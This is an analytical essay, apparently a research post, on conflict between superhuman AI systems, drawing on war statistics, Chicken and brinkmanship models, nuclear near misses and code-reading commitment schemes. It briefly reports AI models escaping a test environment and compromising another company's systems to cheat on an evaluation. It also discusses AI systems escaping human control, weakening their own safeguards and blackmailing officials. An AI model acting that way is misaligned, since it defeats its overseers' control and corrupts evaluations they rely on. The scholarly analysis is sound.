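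These totals leave out many states, including the Indigenous nations of North America and Australia, which the standard dataset excludes. Griffiths (2025), who has helped to map the states of the nineteenth century, thinks most quantitative studies cover only about a tenth of them. Hundreds more, mainly in Africa and Asia, had largely disappeared by the start of the twentieth century as European empires spread. Most of that land is independent again, though seldom under the states that lost it. The standard data therefore have the least coverage of wars between very unequal sides, which are the most likely to have had lasting results.

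But some conquered states later regain their independence. Between 1936 and 1940, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union took over Ethiopia, Austria, Czechoslovakia, Albania, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All eight became independent again, although the Baltic states did not do so until 1991. The kingdoms of Hanover and the Two Sicilies, which Prussia and Italy absorbed in the 1860s, never did, and before long few people were trying to restore them.

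Conquest also became much rarer after 1945. Not Even Past's *Putin's Effort to Make Conquest Acceptable Again* cites Fazal as observing that large countries conquered small ones about once every three years between the French Revolution and the Second World War. Fazal attributes the change to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences shifted. If she is right, defeated states have survived since 1945 in large part because a powerful outsider wanted them to.

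*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) also argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are particularly likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Great powers rarely die. Austria-Hungary, the clearest modern exception, broke up along national lines in 1918, and no victor absorbed the whole of it. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reviewing a book by the political scientist Lemke, reports that defeat raises the risk of death, both for states and for groups that hold territory without recognition.

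### Have large wars become rarer?

The twentieth century's recoveries would be less reassuring if the next great war could be far worse than the last. War deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values occur much more often than in a bell curve, and a few of them can add up to more than all the rest. The two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in wars between states since the 1820s.

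In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analyzed the death tolls of 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. Among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the chance that a war exceeds *x* deaths is roughly (*x*/7,061)<sup>−0.53</sup>, so a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. About one in sixty of these wars should be as deadly as the Second World War, which caused about 16.6 million battle deaths. Because the distribution has such a heavy tail, the average of past wars is a poor guide, since a single new war can change it greatly.

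Clauset also asked whether the relative peace since 1945 marks a real change. There were 19 large wars, which he defined as the deadliest quarter, between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. But similar quiet periods came up fairly often in simulated histories where the underlying risk never changed. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he estimated that the peace would have to last nearly a hundred more years before anyone could distinguish it from good luck. He also conceded that 95 wars, few of them large, make for a weak test. The risk may have fallen in 1945 without his test detecting it.

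In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller separates how often states start fighting from how far the fighting escalates. He found that states had started fewer conflicts since the end of the Cold War, but he saw no downward trend in how deadly wars became once they had begun.

Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett are more optimistic in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (2006). Using revised figures for 1900 to 2002, they found that the risk of dying in battle fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. Braumoeller objected to measuring deaths per head, because population growth alone can lower the rate. Both findings could be true, since a person born in 1990 may be much less likely to die in a war than one born in 1890 even if a war between major powers could still grow as large as ever.

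### Conquests that nobody undid

A war's death toll doesn't reliably predict how long its results last. The Second World War is the deadliest in Clauset's data, but Germany and Japan, which lost it, are both still states today. Rome killed far fewer people when it destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, but the Carthaginian state was never restored.

Carthage had recovered once before. After losing its second war with Rome in 201 BC, it surrendered its overseas possessions and nearly all its warships and agreed to pay 10,000 talents of silver over fifty years. Ten years later it was rich enough to offer the whole remaining sum at once. Its recovery alarmed some Romans, who wanted the city destroyed. When Rome sent an army in 149 BC, the Carthaginians capitulated in the hope of peace, handing over hostages and then their weapons. The Roman consuls waited until they had the weapons before ordering the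 Carthaginians to abandon the city and settle ten miles inland. The Carthaginians fought for three years with whatever arms they could make, and lost. The Romans burned the city and sold the survivors into slavery.

The Romans later founded a colony on the site, and it grew into one of the largest cities in the western empire. This fits Davis and Weinstein's view that Japanese cities recovered largely because their locations kept their natural advantages. Spanish soldiers and their Indigenous allies took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, and Mexico City now stands on its ruins. Although both places became great cities again, neither defeated state returned.

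One difference from the wars of 1914 and 1939 is the gap in power. Rome in 149 BC was vastly stronger than Carthage, whereas the two sides in each world war were close enough in strength to fight for years. But a gap can also open during a war. Hernán Cortés landed with a few hundred soldiers and won because tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others joined him, and because smallpox struck the Aztecs during the fighting. Germany was also helpless by May 1945, and its conquerors could have done almost anything to it. A large gap allows the winner to make its victory permanent if it wants to.

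Destroying the loser's institutions also helps make the results last, though the victor need not destroy all of them. The Romans left no Carthaginian government or citizen body. The Spanish kept many local nobles and towns in place to collect tribute, but removing the Aztec rulers was enough to keep the old state from returning. Abolishing a state does not always last, since Poland's neighbours abolished the Polish state in 1795 and Poles rebuilt one in 1918.

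Poland could return because the three empires that had divided it collapsed at the end of the same war. West Germany recovered its independence quickly because its conquerors fell out with one another, and the Americans wanted a strong German state on their side. No other power was in a position to rescue Carthage, since Rome had already beaten Macedon. The Aztecs' neighbours had helped to destroy them. Judging from these cases, the loser's best hope seems to be that the victor has a serious rival or eventually declines. A few well-known examples can't establish this, but it fits Fazal's explanation for why conquest became rare after 1945.

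### What recovery would require after an AI war

The loser of a war between superhuman AI systems could recover as Germany and Japan did after 1945 only if enough of it survived to rebuild. Backups would help an AI system survive, but they would not help the humans killed in the war.

There would also have to be a third power left that wanted the loser restored and that the victor could not overrule. That power might prefer to take the data centres for itself, as Poland's neighbours divided Poland. Without such a power, the loser would have to wait for the victor to weaken or change its mind. Every empire so far has eventually done one or the other, but an AI regime that had locked in its values might do neither.

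The loser would also need time to recover. Germany and Japan took 15 to 20 years, at a time when the leading economies grew by a few per cent a year and were open to trade with them. If Karnofsky is right about how large an advantage a few months' lead in AI could give, a defeated system that spent just one year rebuilding might never catch up, even if nobody suppressed it.

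## Does a more destructive war become rare enough to make up for it?

The worse a war would be, the harder both sides should try to avoid it. Premise 3 of the argument for accommodation is that expected losses still rise, because the chance of war falls more slowly than the damage grows. The game of Chicken, which theorists often use to model nuclear confrontations, shows how that premise could be false.

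### A game of Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Here, two AI systems claim the same data centres. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to dare (move to seize them) or yield. The prize is worth 1. If both yield, each gets 1/2. If one dares and the other yields, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. If both dare, they fight, and each gets −*C*, where *C* is positive. War is therefore worse than giving up the entire prize, whereas in the earlier example based on Fearon's work each side still valued war at 30 out of 100.

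Suppose each side dares with probability *p*. Yielding is then worth (1 − *p*)/2 on average, because it brings 1/2 when the other side yields and nothing when it dares. Daring is worth (1 − *p*) − *pC*. In equilibrium neither side can gain by changing its odds, so the two must be equal:

(1 − *p*)/2 = (1 − *p*) − *pC*, which gives *p* = 1/(1 + 2*C*).

Both sides dare with probability *p*², so each side's expected loss from a clash is *C*/(1 + 2*C*)².

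At *C* = 10, each side dares in one dispute out of 21 and they clash in one out of 441, so the expected loss is about 0.023. At *C* = 1,000, they clash about once in four million disputes, and the expected loss is 0.00025. War is a hundred times worse than at *C* = 10 but about nine thousand times rarer. The two sides are slightly better off overall because they share the prize peacefully more often.

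Wars may also start by accident. Suppose this happens with probability 0.001, whatever the players choose. This gives neither side a reason to change its odds of daring, because an accident is as likely to hit a side that yields as one that dares. The risk adds about 0.001 × *C* to the expected loss.

| Cost of war (*C*) | Chance of a deliberate clash | Expected loss from clashes | Expected loss including accidents |
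|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 441 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| 15 | 1 in 961 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 1 in 40,401 | 0.0025 | 0.102 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 4 million | 0.00025 | 1.000 |

The total expected loss now falls until *C* is about 15 and then rises. At *C* = 1,000, each side expects to lose as much as the whole prize is worth, almost all of it through accidents. If accidents happened only once in a million disputes, the expected loss would keep falling until *C* reached about 500. For *C* = 1,000 to be no worse than *C* = 10, the accident rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 31,000. In this model, then, premise 3 is true if fear doesn't reduce some part of the risk and that part is large enough to matter.

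### What the model leaves out

Chicken has two other equilibria, in which one side always dares and the other always yields. The two sides then never clash on purpose, however small *C* is, so making war more destructive only makes accidents worse. But each side wants to be the one that dares, and if both commit to daring, they again face DiGiovanni's problem of incompatible demands.

In the mixed equilibrium, each side dares with whatever probability makes the other side indifferent between daring and not daring, so that probability depends on how bad war would be for the other side. If war becomes worse for A alone, B dares less often and A behaves as before, though most people would expect A to become more careful. The steep fall in the chance of war shows that war could become rarer faster than it becomes more destructive, but it isn't a forecast.

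Bystanders are a bigger omission, since their deaths count towards *C* and the bargaining range only if a player cares about them. Two AI systems that are indifferent to human deaths and each put the cost of war at 10 would go to war in one dispute out of 441, whether or not the war killed every human being. Weapons that are worse for people but no worse for the machines therefore increase humanity's expected loss in proportion to the added harm, because they don't make war any rarer.

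### Threats that leave something to chance

The accidents described so far were bad luck, but the economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear powers also make use of the risk of accidents. He compared the two sides to climbers on a crumbling cliff. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump, but "one can credibly threaten to fall off accidentally by standing near the brink". *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) applies his idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, since that would have been suicidal, but he could start a blockade that might escalate out of control.

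A side that already holds something worth 1 will give it up once the risk of war, *r*, makes the expected value of keeping it negative. If *C* is the loss from war, this happens when (1 − *r*) − *rC* < 0, or *r* > 1/(1 + *C*). The threatener has to create a risk of about 9 per cent if *C* is 10, but only 0.1 per cent if *C* is 1,000. More destructive weapons therefore let a threat work at a much smaller risk of war. But each side's expected loss from war while the threat is in force, *rC*, stays about the same, at 0.91 in the first case and almost exactly 1 in the second.

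Even this result assumes that leaders can adjust the risk finely. A threatener who can't get it below 1 per cent faces an expected loss of 10 if the loss from war is 1,000. Nobody had such fine control in 1962. Dixit and colleagues report that Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the blockade began, and later at between a third and a half. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the working groups, thought it was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He later decided that the senior officials had been right, and that his own estimate was too low because he hadn't known how far they were losing control of events.

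Their own model is a version of Chicken played over thirteen days. Neither leader knows how bad the other thinks war would be. Each leader's rating of war could be anything from 0 to 10, on a scale where backing down is 1. If neither backs down on a given day, war breaks out with a probability that starts at 1 per cent and reaches certainty on the last day. The accumulated chance of war came to nearly 60 per cent if neither side backed down, but most crises in the model would end sooner. By 22 October, a week in, only a leader who rated war below about 4.3 would still have been holding out, and the chance that both leaders rated it that low was 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18 per cent.

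When Dixit and colleagues varied the upper limit on how bad war could be for a leader from 5 to 20, the risk of war hardly changed, partly because the leaders who stay in longest are the ones who mind war least. The model's daily risks are also guesses, and it treats them as fixed on the grounds that neither leader could control them. If leaders facing a worse war would have kept tighter control of their forces, we should expect a bigger effect.

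A policy roundtable by RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, points out that the strategy works only if war by accident is a real possibility. Two AI systems that had made accidents impossible could no longer threaten each other this way, so a system that wanted to keep the threat would have a reason to leave some of its own safeguards weak.

### What the nuclear record can show

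Great powers have not fought each other directly since 1945, which Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, calls the defining feature of international politics in that period. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, gives the usual optimistic explanation that the terror of nuclear war makes such a conflict highly unlikely. The record is consistent with that explanation, but it is nearly as consistent with less comforting ones.

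Suppose that great powers used to fight a general war once every 50 years, and that a nuclear one would be 50 times as bad. For expected losses to be no higher than before, such wars must come at most once every 2,500 years. At that rate, the chance of having none in the 81 years since 1945 is 97 per cent. If they come once every 500 years, expected losses are five times what they were before, but the chance of having none in 81 years is still 85 per cent. If nuclear weapons had not changed how often general wars occur, it would be about 19 per cent. The absence of such a war since 1945 is decent evidence that the risk has fallen, though Clauset's work on earlier wars suggests caution even there. It is almost no evidence about whether the risk has fallen far enough. And if the next war would kill everyone, people could only ever observe a record without one.

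Near misses might supply the missing information. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe in *Too Close for Comfort* thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they believe somebody nearly used nuclear weapons. In 1979 the American warning system treated a training tape as a real attack, and the next year a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. In 1995 Russia mistook a research rocket for a possible missile. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions.

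*“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that the people in charge were careful, with rare exceptions, and that the incidents ranged from not so close to very distant. This disagreement greatly affects the estimated risk of war. The chance of at least one nuclear war was about 75 per cent if each of the thirteen cases had a 10 per cent chance of causing one, but 1.3 per cent if each had a 0.1 per cent chance.

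More documents may not settle how close past crises came to nuclear war. During the Cuban crisis, the US Navy cornered a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, the captain wanted to fire and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree. In a more recent one, which Dixit and colleagues summarise, flares from American aircraft convinced the captain that he was under attack. A signalman stuck in the conning tower ahead of Arkhipov kept him outside long enough to see an American ship signalling an apology. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, cite a third account, in which the submarine was never close to firing. They compiled 60 historical incidents, including the one actual nuclear war, but declined to estimate the probability of another nuclear war because it would take too much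 guesswork.

Tertrais seems right that a false alarm followed by a correct decision is partly evidence of a working safeguard. But in several of these stories the safeguard was one person's judgement under pressure, which nobody had designed or could count on. Pelopidas, one of Lewis's co-authors, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear crises is itself dangerous.

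Of the thirteen cases that Lewis and colleagues list, seven arose during or just after a confrontation: four around the Cuban crisis, one in the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and two between India and Pakistan. Accommodation might have shortened or avoided some of those confrontations. The other six cases called for better equipment and procedures, since yielding in a dispute does not prevent faults such as a chip failing when there is no confrontation.

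### Smaller wars under a nuclear ceiling

If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can start a smaller one more safely. Glenn Snyder described this in 1965, and it is now known as the stability–instability paradox. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, near Kargil. The two countries fought over them for about two months. Both kept the fighting limited, as the paradox suggests, but Lewis and colleagues still count the crisis as a nuclear near miss.

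The paradox therefore undermines the comforting part of the Chicken result. Fear of the worst war may make that war much less likely to start deliberately, but it may also encourage smaller fights, and each one is another chance for an accident. If smaller fights become ten times as common and each is as risky as before, the accident term grows tenfold.

In a later model of brinkmanship, Powell formalised the paradox by assuming a trade-off between power and risk. A challenger that brings more force to a fight is more likely both to win and to cause a catastrophe, so it brings less when it expects a determined defender. In Schram's model, the risk of a conventional war depends instead on how long it lasts, since every week brings more chances for a false alarm or a misread map. Evenly matched sides fight for longer. If the defender wins with probability *p*, the chance that the war turns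 nuclear is *n*/(*n* + *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*))), where *n* is how accident-prone the two sides are and *α* is how quickly wars end by ordinary means. With *n* = 0.04 and *α* = 1, that chance is 1 per cent in an even fight and 0.36 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

Fear of accidents can therefore make a state attack harder, to end the war sooner. Schram thinks this helps to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly. He expects the nuclear era to have fewer conflicts, but some of them to be more aggressive than they would have been without nuclear weapons. An AI system that reasoned the same way might respect its rival's strength for years and then, once a fight seemed unavoidable, attack with full force.

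### Would AI systems have more accidents or fewer?

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about this. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns of "flash wars", in which automated systems react to one another so fast that they do great harm before any human can understand what is happening and stop it. In past crises, leaders had at least a little time to talk and think about what the other side meant. Brundage argues that hotlines may be too slow for a flash war, and that AI systems may not be deterred from escalating as people are. Researchers have begun to test the second point by having language models play wargames. Brundage also notes that nuclear hotlines were set up only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown the need for them.

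The term "flash war" comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, a fifteen-minute plunge. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, says escalating interactions between trading algorithms contributed to it. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. But two warring AI systems would have nothing like an exchange above them to pause the fighting, and nobody can cancel an attack that has already killed people. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, adds that current rules on human judgement in the use of military AI may not cover such rapid escalation.

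Kreps, a political scientist, replies that crises escalate mainly because each side misreads the other, and that AGI could reduce the misreading. A government could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade before ordering one. If both sides' forecasts roughly agreed, each would know better which actions would alarm the other. Kreps assumes that rivals can see a fair amount of each other's progress, and concedes that a state might gain an edge by hiding its own. She also accepts that errors could compound if leaders trusted the forecasts too much. Her argument is about AI that advises human leaders, and it applies to AI systems that fight on their own behalf only if they too have time to consult a forecast before they act.

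Whether AI systems have time to check a warning depends partly on the weapons. A long-range missile takes around half an hour to arrive. Human leaders have to spend much of that time working out whether the warning is real, whereas an AI system might do it in seconds and use the rest to check again, so faster thinking should mean fewer mistakes about missiles. But an attack on a computer network may do its damage as quickly as the defender can think, and two systems fighting over data centres would probably start with that kind of attack. If Fearon is right that AGI will not end countries' vulnerability to nuclear attack, accidental nuclear war would also remain possible.

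AI systems may interact so often that tiny error rates matter. Suppose two of them probe each other's networks 10,000 times a day, and each probe has a one-in-a-billion chance of setting off a war. The chance of war would then be about 0.4 per cent a year and 31 per cent over a century. Copies of the same system might also make the same mistake, so consulting a second copy could add little. Lewis and colleagues credit several people with breaking the rules when the rules pointed towards war, which a system that follows its orders perfectly would never do. A superhuman system might recognise a false alarm, but that would help only if its designers had left it free to act on its doubts.

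They could also build in a delay before any retaliation. Baum and colleagues describe a trade-off that nuclear powers already face, in which keeping weapons on high alert is thought to strengthen deterrence but makes an accidental launch more likely. Backups could ease this trade-off. A system whose copies and weapons would survive any first strike can wait a day to confirm that an attack was real, and its rival still has reason to fear retaliation. A system that expects a first strike to disable it has to respond within seconds, and two such systems facing each other are the most likely to fight a flash war.

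## Would superhuman AI systems avoid war better than states do?

No government can fully prove to a rival that it will keep a promise, because the rival can't observe its leaders' intentions and later leaders may want something else. AI systems are software, which a rival could in principle read, copy and test. They may therefore be able to avoid private information and commitment problems, two causes of war that governments can't eliminate. Fearon, who wrote the standard account of those causes, expects less to change. In 2025 he argued that great powers with advanced AI will still be able to destroy one another's cities, and that this will continue to restrain them.

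### What software can do that governments cannot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose each player submits a computer program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would detect the difference and betray it. The players can then rely on each other without a court to enforce the deal.

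Requiring an exact match is fragile, since one stray character would end the cooperation. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on a more robust design by Caspar Oesterheld. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates what its opponent would do against it and does the same. If the probability is 1 per cent, two such programs simulate each other through about a hundred levels on average before a simulated one cooperates outright. Every level above then copies that choice. A program that always betrays gets cooperation from it only 1 per cent of the time.

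Reading code could also prevent wars caused by private information. Suppose system A does not know whether system B is weak, with a 40 per cent chance of winning a war over the data centres, or strong, with an 80 per cent chance. If the data centres are worth 100 and each side would lose 20 by fighting, a weak B would accept 20, but a strong B would insist on 60. If A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is strong, its best offer is 20. That gives A an average of 60, because it keeps 80 three times in four and expects to gain nothing from fighting a strong B. Offering 60 would leave it with 40 for certain. But a strong B would refuse 20, and they would fight.

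B could prevent this war by proving its strength. In simple cases, every system has a reason to do so. The strongest systems prove their strength to get better terms. Rivals then conclude that any system that stays silent must be weaker, which gives the next strongest a reason to prove their strength too, and so on.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a case where this fails. B has a weak point at one of two sites, and inspectors who came to measure B's strength would also learn which site it is. A would not launch a sneak attack without knowing the site, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong one than it would gain by hitting the right one. If it learned the site, it would attack. A strong B may therefore prefer war to inspection.

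Their solution is for B to reveal its strength only if A has bound itself not to exploit whatever else it learns. AI systems might manage this by putting copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. The copies report only what both sides have agreed to reveal, and the box deletes its contents if either tries to send out more. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if systems can make such conditional disclosures, any deal can be stable if it gives each side at least what it could secure while the others were trying to punish it. That covers every efficient deal, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting another. It also covers many bad deals, so the theorem shows that peace is possible but not that the systems would choose it.

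Two AI systems could also make what Clifton calls a "value handshake" by building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Like MacAskill's treaty between two countries, this would remove the commitment problem. If both sides gave the successor their chips and weapons, they could even draw lots for something they could not divide, because the loser would have no forces left to contest the result.

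In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose a more modest arrangement, in which each state would keep its own AI agents but build them to refuse any instruction that would breach a particular treaty. A rival would still have to check that the state had no agents in reserve without this restriction.

### Why these devices may come too late

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, accept that such devices could help but give several reasons why AI systems might fight anyway, including time pressure. A system that its rivals cannot read might be able to design a readable successor, but if the work is slow and difficult, the system could fall critically behind in the meantime. If a few months' lead is worth as much as Karnofsky thinks, few systems would spend half a year making themselves easier to inspect.

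AI systems may also learn to start destructive conflicts well before they can design successors or inspect how a rival works. So far, the abilities seem to be arriving in that order. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026) recounts in *We're all going to die?* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. By contrast, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no AI system had the transparency or the ability to bind itself that their scheme for avoiding conflict requires.

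Some things may stay hard to verify however capable the systems become. A rival's willingness to fight could depend on so many factors that a system could discover it only by running computationally demanding simulations of the rival in many hypothetical crises. A system may also find it hard to prove that the program it offers for inspection is the one that controls its weapons.

Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests a way to narrow that gap. A chip can do only a limited number of calculations a second, so inspectors could try to account for how most of a country's computing power has been used and reduce the unexplained remainder. This would make a hidden system harder to run, but it would not help anyone interpret a disclosed one. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that two separately trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated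 beforehand. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that requiring players to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible designs.

### Perfect transparency and incompatible demands

Even with perfect verification, AI systems could still make incompatible commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get nothing.

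Each assistant can read the other's code perfectly. Suppose each player expects the other to send a flexible assistant, which holds out for its own favourite slot unless it sees that its opponent will never give way. The best reply is a stubborn assistant that never gives way. If both players reason like this, their assistants pick different slots and nobody meets. Accepting the other side's favourite guarantees a payoff of 1, so sending a stubborn assistant is the better choice whenever a player puts the chance of facing a flexible one above one in three. Transparency contributes to this failure, because a flexible assistant gives way only when it can read that its opponent will not.

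DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program first predicts the outcome if both sides stuck to their usual strategies. If that outcome is a clash, the programs switch to one that is better for both sides, such as slot 3. Assuming that nobody punishes a willingness to renegotiate, along with some similar assumptions, each player prefers to use such a program. Each player then gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it.

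That floor is low, at 1 in the meeting example and 0 in the earlier game of Chicken, where 0 is the value of giving up the whole prize. But when war is worth −1,000, replacing it with 0 removes almost all the harm from deliberate clashes. Accidental clashes would remain. The proof also assumes that both sides take part and can read each other's code exactly, which early systems may be unable to do.

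These devices would also fail on a system that would rather fight than settle. Clifton's example is an unforgiving system that would punish its rival indefinitely rather than accept anything but its preferred terms. Inspecting a copy of it would only confirm that war was coming. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely.

### Why a little more credibility can be worse

Clifton warns that improvements in credibility that fall short of perfection may not always make war less likely, because systems whose threats are more believable may make more of them.

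Suppose a system can threaten to wreck some of its rival's machines unless the rival pays 20. Half of all rivals would lose 100 from the attack and half would lose 30, and the system cannot tell which kind it faces. A rival pays if it expects to lose more than 20 by refusing.

If rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance that the system would carry out its threat, they expect to lose 10 or 3 by refusing. Nobody gives in, so threats are pointless. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the expected losses are 50 and 15. The more vulnerable half now give in, which makes threats worthwhile as long as the system would lose less than 40 by carrying one out. The other half refuse, and the system carries out its threat against half of those. A quarter of all threats therefore end in destruction, where before there was none. At 90 per cent the expected losses are 90 and 27, so everyone gives in and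 the destruction stops, but the rivals are hardly better off.

In this example the dangerous level of credibility is in the middle, and AI systems that improve gradually would have to pass through it. Clifton reports that unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports the general point. AI systems that are better able to make commitments could also make more incompatible ones, so Clifton is unsure whether working on this ability would reduce the overall losses from conflict.

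### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is about states that own advanced AI. Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do the most harm to the enemy's civilians. A country with nuclear weapons does not, which is why North Korea, with 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion. Fearon argues that even explosive economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer an opponent that could still destroy its cities.

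He compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and skill decide the result. Nuclear crises are more like auctions, where each side bids by running a higher risk of escalation, and the side that cares more about the issue may outbid a stronger one. For size and skill to decide the result again, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all the other side's weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

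Fearon considers four ways this might happen. An AI system might break into the enemy's nuclear command network, in which case the enemy should physically disconnect that network from all others. It might brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network, or even the country's leaders. Fearon is not sure what anyone could do about that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems. It might build a perfect missile shield, and the enemy could respond by smuggling small bombs past it, the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Finally, it might detect all the smuggling, which Fearon says "would really be something."

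These exchanges support his objection to what he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If we assume AI can do anything physics allows, he argues, no policy could protect us, and the only rational course would be to destroy all AI research immediately, by force if necessary. He asks instead what even a superintelligent system could not do. It could not predict a general's private coin toss, for instance, or test a forecast about a kind of war that has never happened. It would also need factories to build the weapons it designed, and people would have to agree on thousands of decisions along the way. The need for human agreement applies less to AI systems that run their own factories.

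A disarming first strike is the clearest case. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. If the plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent per step it would still fail about one time in ten, and the attacker could lose several cities as a result. Nobody could rehearse the attack to learn the true figures. The defender could lower the odds further with decoys, or by keeping missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies cannot follow.

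This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to make nuclear weapons useless overnight. It is weaker against the second scenario, because spies have long blackmailed officers, and a superhuman version of that is easier to imagine than a perfect missile shield. It might require blackmailing only a few well-placed people. Fearon also accepts that if AI weakened existing deterrents, the race to restore them could be dangerous.

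Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, give that danger more weight than Fearon does. They agree that nuclear arsenals may withstand AI, since the weapons use old technology, are not on any network, and in many cases are deep under the sea. But they leave open the possibility, raised by Leopold Aschenbrenner, that superintelligent systems could locate the weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They argue that if deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, although it may win many proxy wars where a nuclear threat would not be credible.

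If deterrence seems likely to fail, states may take desperate steps to save it. The United States might let more people order a launch, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by assassinating the president. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a coded signal. Such measures would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. In the Chicken model, accidents are the part of the risk that matters most when war is very destructive.

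### What could an AI system offer as a hostage?

Fearon says he has no considered views on AI systems that act for themselves, and his argument does not obviously extend to them. Nuclear deterrence works because each country's people are hostages to the other side. Gunitsky asks what an AI system that had escaped human control could put up as collateral, since it would have no territory, population or industry.

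Gunitsky argues that an enemy's threat to shut down an AI system would deter the system only if it foresaw the punishment and valued its own continued existence. Software that anyone can copy to another server may not value its existence in this way.

His objection applies better to a stray program than to a system that holds data centres. Whatever such a system wants, it probably needs chips and electricity to get it, so losing them would seriously set it back even if it didn't care about its own survival. But data centres make worse hostages than cities, because the rival wants them too and would lose part of the prize by destroying them. The rival might do better to seize them, which would give it more resources and disarm its opponent.

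Backups also complicate deterrence, which requires that each side can strike back after an attack and that each has something to lose. A system with hidden copies and hidden weapons can strike back more reliably, but has less to fear from an attack.

Gunitsky considers the study of how civilians control their armed forces a better guide than nuclear theory, since it deals with a less capable master managing a more capable servant. That may be right for an AI system and its developers, but it has little bearing on two rival systems, because neither is supposed to obey the other.

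### When both sides are machines

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humans and AI systems of roughly equal power and concludes that the common causes of war would be unusually severe. He sets aside much stronger AI systems because the model doesn't apply when one side has no need to bargain. Some of his reasons depend on how different the two sides are, so they should be weaker for a conflict between two AI systems.

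Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war, because they have never fought one and scores on AI benchmarks don't convert into odds of victory. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings. These problems would apply to two AI systems too, since they would have no earlier wars to learn from. Goldstein worries that humans and AI systems would reason differently from the same evidence, and that humans might be overconfident because they thought of AI as a docile tool. Two AI systems would be unlikely to underestimate each other in that way, and they might read the evidence similarly if they had similar training.

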